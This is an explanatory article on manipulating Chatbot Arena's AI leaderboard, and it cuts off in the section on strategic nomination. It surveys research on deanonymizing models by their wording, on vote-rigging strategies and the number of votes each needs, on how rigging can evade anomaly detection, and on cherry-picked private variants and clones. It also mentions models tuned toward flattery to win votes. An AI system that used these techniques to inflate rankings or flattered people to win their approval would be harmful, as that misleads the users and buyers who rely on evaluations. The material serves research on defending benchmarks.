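# Can Chatbot Arena's Rankings Be Gamed? Vote Manipulation and Optimizing for the Crowd

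## How does Arena turn votes into a ranking, and how firm is a rank?

Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. Arena uses millions of these choices to rank models that write text, and it has separate rankings for code, images, video and other work. The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) notes that such rankings affect which model people use, how much publicity and funding a company gets, and eventually its revenue. Companies therefore have a reason to look for ways to raise their rank without building a better model. How easily they could do so depends on how Arena produces the ranking.

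### From prompt to vote

Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) describes how each comparison, called a battle, works. The user submits a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the answer they prefer. Arena shows the models' names only after the vote. If the user asks a follow-up question before voting, the same two models reply. After a vote, Arena draws a new pair.

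Anonymity is the main safeguard in this design, since voters who don't know which company's model wrote an answer cannot favor it for its reputation. Arena's *FAQ* limits the rankings to votes cast while the names are hidden. Votes from the site's Side by Side mode, where users choose the two models, do not count. The project's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), stresses that models are paired at random and that users supply new prompts, so companies have no fixed set of test questions to study in advance.

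Some votes now come from people who did not set out to judge answers. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles in March 2026 and began counting the votes in May. Even without cheating, the raw votes reflected more than the quality of the answers. Voters favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a correction for each bias to its statistics.

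### From research project to company

The site began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, run by a group called LMSYS. According to The Next Web (2026), Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, both postdoctoral researchers at Berkeley, founded LMArena with Ion Stoica, a professor there who had advised the project; the company incorporated in April 2025. That September it launched its first commercial product, AI Evaluations, which analyzes how models perform with the site's users. The product was intended for businesses, developers and "model labs", the providers whose models LMArena ranks.

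Arena has grown quickly since then. In June 2026, Angelopoulos announced in *$100M in eight months* that annualized revenue (current revenue projected over a full year) had passed $100 million. He also reported more than 82 million votes across all the leaderboards and more than 10 million visitors a month. Reuters reported a valuation of $1.7 billion in January 2026, and it had reached $3.1 billion by October, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

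LMArena sells to the companies it ranks, which is a conflict of interest but not evidence that its rankings are skewed. Outsiders can check some of its work because it has released the code that computes its leaderboards and publishes a portion of its votes. Researchers can rebuild a ranking from the released votes and see what would change it, but they cannot do the same with the full live leaderboard.

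### From votes to a score

A plain percentage of battles won would be a poor basis for a ranking, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors by paired contests. It gives every model a single number for strength. If models A and B have strengths a and b, the chance that a voter prefers A is

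P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If models A and B are equally strong, A has a 50% chance of winning, and that chance rises toward 100% as A's lead in strength grows. The strengths can't be observed directly, so a computer searches for the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. The formula accepts only wins and losses. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Arena includes ties by counting each win or loss twice and each tie as one win and one loss.

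The formula depends only on the difference between two strengths, so the scale is a matter of choice. Arena borrows the one used for chess ratings, known as Elo, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. To fix the zero point it pins one older model to a set value; when Huang and colleagues wrote, this was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, at 1,114. The result is the Arena score, and the chance of winning becomes

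P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A lead of 10 points gives an exponent of −10/400, or −0.025. Ten to that power is about 0.944, and 1/1.944 is 51.4%. Other leads work out as follows.

| Lead in Arena score | Expected share of battles won |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 34 | 54.9% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Arena computes these numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, though people often call them Elo scores. Elo updates a rating after each game and gives recent results more weight. As Fleisig and colleagues explain, Bradley-Terry weighs all votes equally, whenever users cast them, and assumes that a model's strength does not change.

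Arena calculates all the models' strengths together. Suppose A beats B in 64% of battles and B beats C in 64%. That puts A 200 points above C, so the formula predicts that A would beat C about 76% of the time, even if the two have never met. If C then starts beating B more often, the estimate for A changes too. A model's score therefore depends partly on battles it wasn't in, which is important for vote rigging.

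The method is also less accurate when some models have fought far more battles than others. University of Michigan (2025) researchers compared several ranking systems and found that Bradley-Terry, which Arena adopted in December 2023, was accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models. When they were uneven, a new model could look stronger than it should. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results. Arena's counts are almost inevitably uneven, since new models arrive every week or so and old ones have had years to collect votes.

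### Why close scores make soft ranks

Every Arena score is an estimate from a limited number of votes. Its confidence interval is a range around the score that shows how far chance alone might have moved it, and this range narrows as votes accumulate. In one table from early November 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) gave a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 1,503, plus or minus 26, based on 562 votes. A month later, models with about 14,000 votes typically had a margin of about 7 points.

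Small leads take many votes to establish. If two models face only each other, a 51.4% share of wins falls outside the range that coin tosses would produce 95% of the time only after roughly 4,600 battles. For a 64% share, about 50 battles are enough.

Arena reports this uncertainty next to the rank. Under the method it introduced in November 2025, each model has a raw rank, which is its position by score, and a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst position its interval allows. In an unofficial copy of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) from December 5, Google's top model had 1,491 points and xAI's had 1,481, each with a margin of 7. Google's true score could therefore have been as low as 1,484 and xAI's as high as 1,488. Their raw ranks were first and second, but Google's rank spread was 1 to 2 and xAI's was 1 to 3. Arena treats models with overlapping spreads as tied, which press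 releases that say "number one" usually leave out.

The top of the table is still crowded. On November 22, 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) drew on 9,241,799 votes for 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of another Gemini model. Third and fourth place had the same rounded score, and only 6 points separated fifth place from tenth. The fifteenth model was 34 points behind the leader, so voters would be expected to prefer the leader's answer in about 55% of battles between the two, a difference that a user who tried both for an afternoon might well not notice.

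### How few votes can decide first place

Without assuming any attacker, Huang and colleagues tested whether removing a very small share of the votes, chosen for the greatest possible effect, would change which model came first. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones, and recomputed the full ranking. On Chatbot Arena data, removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the leader. The recomputation confirms every reversal they report, but the method can miss rankings that a small removal would change.

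*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the test to reversing and adding votes. On a published set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing 5 or reversing 3 put a different model on top when those votes were the most damaging ones the paper's method could find. As many as 30 random changes barely affected the overall order.

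They also tried a stricter standard, under which the challenger had to finish so far ahead that the two confidence intervals no longer overlapped. That took about 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets, although several rankings still gave way before 5% of the votes had changed. The fewest changes their method needed to replace the leader, by the ordinary standard, were these:

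| Votes or results | Total | Removed | Reversed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,849 | 50 | 25 | none within 5% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 179 | 12 | none within 5% |
| MT-Bench (prepared questions) | 3,355 | 92 | 46 | none within 5% |
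| NBA basketball, 50 teams | 109,892 | 24 | 15 | 55 |

The basketball row shows that a ranking can be fragile even when nobody supposes the results are fake, since 24 games out of almost 110,000 decide who comes first. Much of this fragility comes from near-ties, and Huang and colleagues found that it depends on the margin between the scores. MT-Bench held up much better than Chatbot Arena, which they think is probably due to its expert judges and carefully built prompts. They found no general difference between human voters and AI judges.

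We can't conclude that three people could overturn today's leaderboard, because the live text table has about 160 times as many votes as the published set, and each vote counts for less as votes accumulate. But the total overstates this protection, because the votes on the models competing for a place matter most, and the newest models have the fewest. In the December 2025 copy of the table, the leader had 13,801 of the 4.7 million votes, less than half the average per model.

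A real voter also has much less power than these researchers gave themselves. Users can add their own votes but cannot delete or reverse other people's, and Arena decides which two models they see. The nine added votes in the first row assume someone who can choose which models meet. That person would not necessarily need to choose who wins, since nine votes were enough even when the higher-scoring model won every added battle. The studies show that the right few votes would be enough, but not whether an outsider could get them counted.

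### Three ways a rank can mislead

Goodhart's law, a rule of thumb named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A public vote on anonymous answers may be a fair guide to quality as long as nobody has much at stake in the outcome. Once a high rank brings in customers and investors, providers have reason to work on the rank itself, which can then diverge from quality in at least three quite different ways.

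One way to game the rankings is dishonest voting. A voter works out which model wrote an answer, despite the anonymity, and votes for a favorite regardless of quality. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations on published votes, so it is mostly about what an attacker could do rather than what anyone has done.

Selective submission can inflate a score even when every vote is sincere. A provider can enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see how each one scores, and publish only the best. Each score is a noisy estimate, so the highest is likely to be partly due to luck.

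Tuning for voters' taste is the hardest of these to call cheating. A provider trains its model to produce what people tend to pick in a quick comparison, such as longer answers, neater formatting or a bit of flattery. The votes are honest, but the rank can mislead a reader who takes it as a sign of accuracy or good advice, which the voters may not have been judging. Arena tries to remove part of this effect with style control, a statistical adjustment for length and formatting.

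## Can voters rig the ranking, and do Arena's defenses stop them?

To rig the ranking, a voter has to identify the models before their names appear and then get enough votes counted. Researchers have found identifying the models fairly easy. It is harder to judge whether enough votes would be counted, because with one small exception the researchers cast their votes in simulations built on records of past battles, not on the live site.

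### Recognizing a model by its words

The obvious way to identify a model is to ask it. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, asking each question 1,000 times. For every model they tested, the answer to "Who are you?" revealed the model's family more than 90% of the time. (The Huang, Shen team, which studied the effect of removing votes, is a different group.) Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model or company name appears, so the researchers also looked for a method that doesn't need a name.

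The researchers collected 50 answers to the same prompt from each of 22 models. Then they trained a simple classifier to separate one target model's answers from a mixture of the others', using only how often each word appeared. On English prompts, it was right 92% to 96% of the time for the seven models they list. Using only the number of words in an answer gave an accuracy of 67% to 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were easier to tell apart on math questions and prompts in other languages, and accuracy passed 95% with the best prompts. Collecting the answers for 200 prompts cost at most $440.

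These answers came directly from the models, outside Arena. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar classifier on answers from the real site and identified 22 to 30 of every 30, depending on the model and the prompts. Recognition is less reliable when the voter has prepared less. Fleisig and colleagues used ordinary Arena prompts and compared each answer with a single sample from the suspected model. For proprietary models, their best guesses were right only 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

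### Why 3,127 votes took 206,000 prompts

Huang, Nasr and colleagues then estimated how many dishonest votes it would take to move a model in the ranking. Arena's founders collaborated on the work, and their team supplied the simulator, which ran on about 1.67 million real votes. The simulated attacker used a strategy called target-only rigging, in which it voted only when it recognized the target model, and always for that model.

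| Simulated change of rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental), 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| LLaMA-13B, 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

An interaction is any prompt sent to Arena, whether or not a vote follows. The two columns differ so much because the attacker can't choose which models appear, so nearly all of its prompts went to battles without the target model. With 129 models and two in each battle, a given model appears about once in 65 battles if Arena draws them evenly, or about 3,200 times in 206,000 interactions.

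The vote column probably also understates how many votes the attack requires. The figure of 3,127 seems to count only battles in which the target appeared, but the simulation assumed that the detector raised a false alarm 5% of the time. About 203,000 of the 206,000 battles did not include the target, so false alarms should have produced some 10,000 misdirected votes, about three times the number of useful ones.

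For a new model, the wait would be shorter. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena may show new and leading models more often. The difference can be large. When Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) sent 100 prompts to the site in October 2024 for *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, a fifth of the answers came from two versions of Yi-Lightning, a model released two days later.

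### Moving a model without voting on it

Target-only rigging leaves most battles unused. Min and colleagues proposed omnipresent rigging, which uses all of them. It works because a model's score depends partly on battles between other models.

Suppose that models A and B never meet, but each has had 100 battles against C. A won 50 and B won 52, so A is level with C, and B is ahead of both by 400 × log₁₀(52/48), or about 14 points. Five more votes for C over B would change B's record to 52 wins and 53 losses, putting it 400 × log₁₀(53/52), or about 3 points, below C. A would then rank above B even though A had no new battles.

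Each vote counts for much less on a real leaderboard, but the attacker can use every battle. Min and colleagues added 20,000 votes to a simulation based on about 1.7 million votes. Omnipresent rigging raised the target by about 10 places on average, while target-only rigging raised it by about 4. These "votes" are what the previous table calls interactions, so the target-only attacker would have met its target only about 310 times.

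Those figures assumed that the attacker could see the models' names and that nobody else was voting. The advantage survived when the researchers dropped these assumptions one at a time:

- With half the battles unidentifiable, omnipresent rigging still gained 4 to 6 places, and target-only rigging gained 3 at most.
- When the target never appeared at all, omnipresent rigging gained 5 or 6 places and target-only rigging gained nothing.
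- Up to 100,000 honest votes from other users cost the attacker about one place.

The climbs in these tests start from 92nd place, though, so they are little evidence of whether rigging could change who is first. The method also requires the attacker to recognize every model, not just one. A classifier covering 25 models named the right one 79% of the time on prompts it had not seen. In a smaller but more realistic simulation, with those 25 models and about 23,000 votes, an attacker using such a classifier raised the target model about 5 places on average with access to past votes and 3 with only the public scores. Target-only rigging raised it fewer than 2 places, even with perfect recognition.

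### Dishonest votes and loaded questions

Fleisig and colleagues tested the same idea in November 2026 under the name strategic voting. Their data covered 55 models and about 100,000 votes, and they let the attacker add up to 10,000 more. When the attacker always cast the vote that helped the target most, models rose by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose more than ten. With a simpler rule, the attacker voted for the target when it appeared and for the weaker model when it didn't. This raised models by up to 15 places and lifted 15 of them into the top five, compared with eight under the first method. The easiest models to move were those just below a cluster of slightly higher scores, because a small gain took them past several rivals.

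In strategic prompting, the attacker asks questions that suit the target model and votes honestly, without needing to identify the models. A model that is unusually good at Hungarian will win more battles if more of the prompts are in Hungarian, so its overall ranking will rise as if it were better in general. In the simulation, gains again reached 15 places, with Reka Core rising from 33rd to 18th, and as few as 500 added prompts changed some models' ranks.

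The largest of these gains may be overstated. The researchers added copies of existing battles and accepted any language with at least 20 battles, so a model that seemed strong in a rare language could have had a short run of luck, which the copying then multiplied. Consistent with this, in their regression, models gained more when their best language had fewer battles. In a real campaign, the model would have to keep winning new battles. Gains don't depend on rare languages, though, since sorting prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematical content gave gains of up to 14 places.

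Larger leaderboards are somewhat protected, because the number of rigged votes needed grows roughly in proportion to their size. When Fleisig and colleagues varied their data from a quarter of its original size to double, the same percentage of rigged votes raised a model by about the same number of places. A rise of two or three places took up to 2% of the votes in their data. On Arena's text leaderboard, which has 9.2 million votes, 2% would be about 185,000. This is a rough estimate, because it extends the trend far beyond the sizes they tested and because a new model with few votes is easier to move. Arena's code and search rankings, which Fleisig and colleagues put at about 100,000 votes each, are much more vulnerable.

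### Making votes expensive

Several defenses aim to raise the price of an attack. Huang, Nasr and colleagues express that price as

cost = (accounts needed × price per account) + (actions × price per action) + cost of the detector

An action is a vote or an interaction, depending on which the site limits. With no defenses, an attacker needs only one account and actions are almost free, so the main expense is the $440 for the detector. A rate limit increases the number of accounts an attacker needs. If Arena allowed 100 prompts per account, for example, climbing from fifth to first would take 2,060 accounts. Requiring a login adds a cost for each account, particularly if it requires a phone number or an established social media profile. The two defenses work best together, because a rate limit does little when new accounts are free. No published trial has tested either defense, and the researchers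 warn that people may use the site differently once they have to identify themselves.

Bot checks are meant to stop automated voting, and they are the only defense outsiders have tested on the live site. Zhao and colleagues used a program to submit their October 2024 prompts, and Arena accepted automated votes despite using two commercial bot-detection services. The researchers voted only for ties to avoid helping any model. It is unclear whether the votes counted toward the ranking, because Arena could have removed them afterward.

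Prompt deduplication could be a stronger defense because it might force attackers to train a new detector for each prompt. Arena has reduced the weight of the most common prompts, and a stricter rule would reject or discount every repeated one. Training a detector for each of 206,000 interactions would cost about $450,000, or $2.20 each. But the detector that Min and colleagues built also worked on unfamiliar prompts, and omnipresent rigging with such prompts still raised the target's rank, so the true cost could be far lower. A provider promoting its own model would have a further advantage because it knows best how that model writes.

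### Spotting dishonest voters

Arena's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena*, describes a test for detecting unusual voters. It compares each vote with earlier votes on the same two models. If 20 of 99 earlier votes went to one model, another vote for it gets a p-value of (20 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.21. One unpopular choice doesn't show that a voter is unusual, so the test adds up −2 log(p) over all of a user's votes and flags the user if the total is higher than chance would explain. It checks at five random points in the user's first 100 votes, so that users find it harder to time their behavior around the checks.

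The researchers tried the test on 25 users with repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" sent 100 times, and 25 normal users. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of the 25 unusual users and wrongly flagged one normal user. The paper reports a success rate of about 90%, but that is the share of flagged users who were in fact unusual. The test missed nearly half of the unusual users. These users were clumsy and had no known plan to promote a model.

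Someone with such a plan can be harder to catch. Huang, Nasr and colleagues designed a related test that exposed attackers who voted at random whenever the target was absent, but it failed against those who imitated ordinary voters. Min and colleagues found the same with omnipresent rigging, where a partly disguised attacker kept more than 85% of the gain and the test detected only about 20% of such attackers. They also tried suspending anyone who gave the same response many times in a row. Even with a lenient limit of 100, this removed 80% of the gain from the simplest target-only attack, but voters who varied their responses would avoid suspension.

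Strategic prompting is even harder to police because it involves no false votes. Fleisig and colleagues know of no leaderboard that guards against it. They suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that a flood of questions in one language can't dominate the ranking. They also worked out a version of the Bradley-Terry model that would do something similar, but did not test it.

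### Changing the data

Arena could also discard improbable votes rather than look for bad voters. In simulations by Min and colleagues, the strictest filter ignored any win by a model that past scores gave less than a 30% chance of winning. Omnipresent rigging still gained 6 or 7 places, compared with about 10 without the filter. The filter would also distort the ranking, because a model with a 25% chance should win a quarter of its battles, and discarding those wins would make the favorite look stronger than it is.

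One proposed defense is to publish slightly wrong scores. An attacker who votes in line with the public ranking to look normal would then reproduce its errors, and Arena, which knows the true scores, could recognize them. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that this worked better the more noise they added. But the noise also scrambled the order of the models, a serious drawback for a site whose purpose is to rank them.

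Altering scores would also conflict with openness. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, now superseded, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025 so that anyone could reproduce it. Arena's current policy refers to releasing a fraction of its data. The gain from rigging, 5 places with past votes and 3 without them, suggests that publishing less makes rigging somewhat harder, but it also makes the ranking harder to audit. Arena does not give security as the reason for the change.

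### Which defenses are in use

Arena's current policy does not list its defenses against dishonest votes. It mentions adjusting how often models appear for "leaderboard integrity" but gives no details. The older policy named fake accounts as a concern and said that optional login and statistical methods were coming. Keeping the details private may be sensible, but it means outsiders have to rely on research papers, some nearly two years old.

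| Defense | Latest public evidence |
|---|---|
| Discarding votes where a model names itself | In use, according to Fleisig and colleagues (November 2026) |
| Bot checks | In use, according to Fleisig and colleagues (November 2026) |
| Rate limits and anomaly detection | In use, according to Huang, Nasr and colleagues (January 2025) |
| Prompt deduplication | In use for the most common prompts, according to Zhao and colleagues (December 2024) |
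| Login | On its way, according to Huang, Nasr and colleagues (January 2025) |
| Filtering improbable votes | Research proposal only |
| Publishing altered scores | Research proposal only |

### Who would want to do it

Providers have the clearest motive to rig the ranking, but prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, give outsiders one too. According to DeFi Rate, both Kalshi and Polymarket have contracts on the best AI model that settle on December 31, 2026, based on Arena's text leaderboard with style control off. Struct's *Will Mistral have the best AI model at the end of January* lists $266,000 of trading by 517 people on that outcome, and its *Will xAI have the best AI model on October 31* shows $1.88 million on whether Anthropic would lead at the end of June 2026.

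If two companies' models share a rank, Polymarket compares their scores, down to the unrounded values, so a fraction of a point, far inside the margin of error, can decide who gets paid. A bettor would only have to reverse the order of two close models at the time of one scheduled check, and could do it by pushing the leader down. In the simulation by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, moving the top model to second place took 557 votes and 35,000 interactions.

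It is unclear whether anyone has done this. In January 2025, Arena said in that paper that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the live ranking. An anonymous forum poster has since claimed to have rigged votes with a script and made money on two markets. LMArena disputed the account, saying its protections would have filtered out such votes, and the claim remains unconfirmed.

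## Can a company raise its rank without building a better model?

A provider can climb the ranking without dishonest votes by testing several unreleased versions of a model, called private variants, and publishing only the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that this practice and unequal access to Arena's data had tilted the ranking toward a few large companies. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, disputed most of the charges and promised some changes.

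### Twenty-seven variants from one company

The researchers studied 243 models from 42 providers, using data from about 2 million battles. Arena removes private variants from the data it publishes, so the researchers also ran a program on the live site from January to March 2025. In 5,864 battles, the program prompted the models to identify themselves and voted only for ties. It found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard, but none from an academic laboratory. Meta had 16 more on the leaderboard for questions about images. The counts rely on the models' answers, which can be wrong, and the researchers could not identify the owners of another 14 variants.

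The timing also matters, because Meta was about to release Llama 4, and companies with no launch that spring may have tested more variants at other times. The Arena version of Llama 4 later turned out not to be the model Meta released. *The Leaderboard Illusion* has since appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The abstract of that version no longer names Meta, but adds that the provider with 27 variants made one model public, which ranked second.

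Both sides had something at stake. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models Arena ranks. They disclose that they began the study because one of those models seemed to be getting too few battles. LMArena became a company the month the paper came out and now sells evaluations to providers.

Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that favored a few companies. LMArena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could use them. It counted nine unreleased models that Cohere had tested since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. But LMArena also promised that a future policy would explicitly allow several variants of a model, which suggests the old one left this unclear. A small laboratory could have read the old policy without realizing it was allowed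 to enter ten versions and keep the best.

### Why the best of ten looks better than it is

Suppose a provider enters ten identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,400. With roughly 1,200 votes per copy, each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, meaning that chance typically moves it by about that much in either direction. The highest of the ten scores will be about 1,415 on average, so if the provider publishes that one, it gains about 15 points without improving the model. Singh and colleagues call this a best-of-N strategy. The average gain is about 6 points with two copies and about 22 with 50.

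The gain shrinks as new votes come in, because it came from luck in the early votes. If Arena keeps the first 1,200 votes and adds 1,200 more, the average gain falls from 15 points to about 8. By 14,000 votes, a typical total for a leading model in December 2025, it is a little over 1 point. If Arena drops the early votes, the gain disappears immediately.

The researchers tried a small version of this on the live site in March 2025. They entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model that answers questions about images, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of about 21 points. If those are 95% margins, identical models would score at least 17 points apart by chance about a quarter of the time.

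LMArena objected that the gap between the two scores was ordinary statistical noise and that the researchers had left out the margins of error, which the May 2025 version of the paper includes. The gap was well within the range of chance, but best-of-N selection takes advantage of such chance differences. A provider free to publish the higher score would have gained four places from noise.

The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Their intervals overlapped too, but equally good models would end up that far apart only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

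### How much a provider could gain

The published estimates for larger numbers of variants run from 11 points to 100.

| Variants tested | Average gain | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 50 identical, 3,000 votes each | 11 points | LMArena's simulation |
| 50 identical, 3,000 votes each | 18 points | Singh and colleagues' formula |
| 20 different | 50 points | Singh and colleagues' simulation |
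| 50 different, 3,000 votes each | 56 points | Singh and colleagues' formula |
| 10, type not stated | 100 points | Singh and colleagues' summary of findings |

The 100-point figure for 10 variants is almost certainly a mistake. It appears only in a summary box, while the main text and the appendix both give about 50 points for 20 variants. Under the same assumptions, 10 variants can't produce a larger gain than 20 variants. The figure may be left over from an earlier draft.

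For identical copies, the two sides are not far apart. The formula in the paper's appendix is

average gain = standard error × √(2 ln N)

where N is the number of variants. With 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6.3 points, so 50 variants give a gain of 18. The formula is an approximation that runs high for numbers like these. An exact calculation gives about 14, midway between the two sides' estimates.

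The larger figures assume that the variants really differ in quality, by an amount the researchers had to choose. In the 56-point example, they set the standard deviation of the variants' true scores to 20 points. LMArena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, that this arbitrary choice determines the whole result. The objection is largely correct, since doubling the standard deviation would nearly double the gain. Only Arena and the providers know how much real variants differ, and neither has published the scores.

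### Luck fades, but a real advantage does not

When variants differ, the one with the highest score is usually both lucky and better liked. In the 56-point example, about nine-tenths of the gain comes from real differences between the variants. The other tenth is luck, which fresh votes would remove, so the main disagreement is about whether the gain from real differences is a problem.

LMArena defends letting companies test multiple versions of a model before release. In its note, it argues that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job", and The Decoder quoted the team as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. According to Arena's FAQ, companies already test many versions privately, and Arena gives the public a say in which ones go ahead.

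Singh and colleagues object that some providers get more tries than others. In one of their simulations, a model family that is weaker on average overtakes a stronger family because its provider tests many variants while the other provider enters only one.

A variant that still leads after 10,000 fresh votes is the one Arena's users prefer, so its score fairly measures their taste. But a provider with 27 variants has already used those users' preferences to choose its entry. A rival that chose its only entry for accuracy in medicine, for example, could rank lower with a model that is just as good for most purposes.

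Readers could judge this better if they knew how many variants were tested to get each score. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), complained that LMArena's first replies did not address the cherry-picking. He asked for a footnote to each top score listing the number of variants tested and all their results. If every variant scored well, the whole family is probably strong. A single high score among many middling ones would suggest cherry-picking.

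### Who gets the battles and the data

Each private variant also brings its provider more battles, and therefore more of the public's questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. LMArena accused the researchers of putting the share of open models at only 8.8% when the official figure was 40.9%, but most of that gap comes from different definitions of "open." The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for open-weight models, which anyone can download but often under a restrictive license. The two add up to 38.6%.

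Arena also showed some models far more often than others. On their peak days in the researchers' sample, one OpenAI model and one Google model each appeared in 34% of battles, while the peak for any model from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, was about 3%. Each peak is the highest of many small daily samples, so the best-of-N effect inflates these numbers too, but not enough to explain a tenfold difference. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience.

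The third complaint is about the models Arena retires. In March and April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had almost no battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The share with almost no battles was 80% for proprietary models and 88% to 89% for open ones, a fairly modest difference.

Retiring a model can distort the ranking because the model keeps a score based on the questions users asked while it was active. Those questions change over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. The researchers simulated four models and two kinds of task, and found that retiring one model as the mix of tasks shifted was enough to reorder the ranking. The effect on the real leaderboard is probably much smaller, because they gave the simulated models extremely uneven abilities. For example, one model beat another 90% of the time on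 the first task and 20% of the time on the second.

### Training on Arena's questions

Singh and colleagues measured how much the extra data could help by training a small Cohere model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

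| Arena's share of the training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model became much better at Arena's kind of question without gaining any general knowledge. The paper calls the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% a relative gain of 112%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result does not show a gain on Arena. The researchers point out that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a test can match Arena well for models in general and still overstate the gains of a model trained on very similar questions, so the size of the gain among human voters remains unknown.

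It is more plausible that Arena data would help at least somewhat, because the same prompts recur on Arena. About a fifth of the 197,217 prompts the researchers examined were repeats, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. The researchers think providers are probably using their Arena data to gain an advantage, but have no direct evidence.

### Entering the same model several times

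A provider can also get extra chances in public by releasing several near-identical models, or clones. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with enough models and votes, Arena's ranking method rewards a provider for cloning any model that has a real but uncertain chance of coming first. Each clone collects its own votes, so it gives the provider another chance at first place. If ten providers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, it holds 5 of the 14 entries and its chance rises to about 36%.

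The researchers then ran simulations that treated Arena's scores from January 1, 2026 as the models' true strengths. Some models rose seven or more places with just one clone. The gains were larger on leaderboards with fewer votes per pair of models, such as coding, and for models with many close rivals.

Their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each provider to rank its own models. If a model scores higher than one its provider ranked above it, the site lowers the higher score to match the lower one. Suppose a provider enters clones X and Y and ranks X first. If X scores 1,500 and Y scores 1,520, Y drops to 1,500. If X scores 1,520 and Y scores 1,500, nothing changes. In both cases the provider's best score is X's, so adding Y gives the provider no extra chance at a high score.

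The method works best when providers rank their models correctly, but they may have reasons not to. A company with a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight one might rank the open one first, so that an unlucky score for the closed model couldn't lower the open one's place on a leaderboard for open models. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the correction separately within each leaderboard. Another version applies it only when two models' confidence intervals overlap, so that clear evidence from voters overrides the provider's ranking. Providers that don't know which of their models is better could find out through private testing. The researchers think this wouldn't let providers benefit unfairly from luck, provided the private votes don't count toward the public score.

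### Adding a model that hurts a rival

A provider can sometimes raise its model's rank by adding copies of a different model that its own model beats more often than rival models do. Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic nomination.

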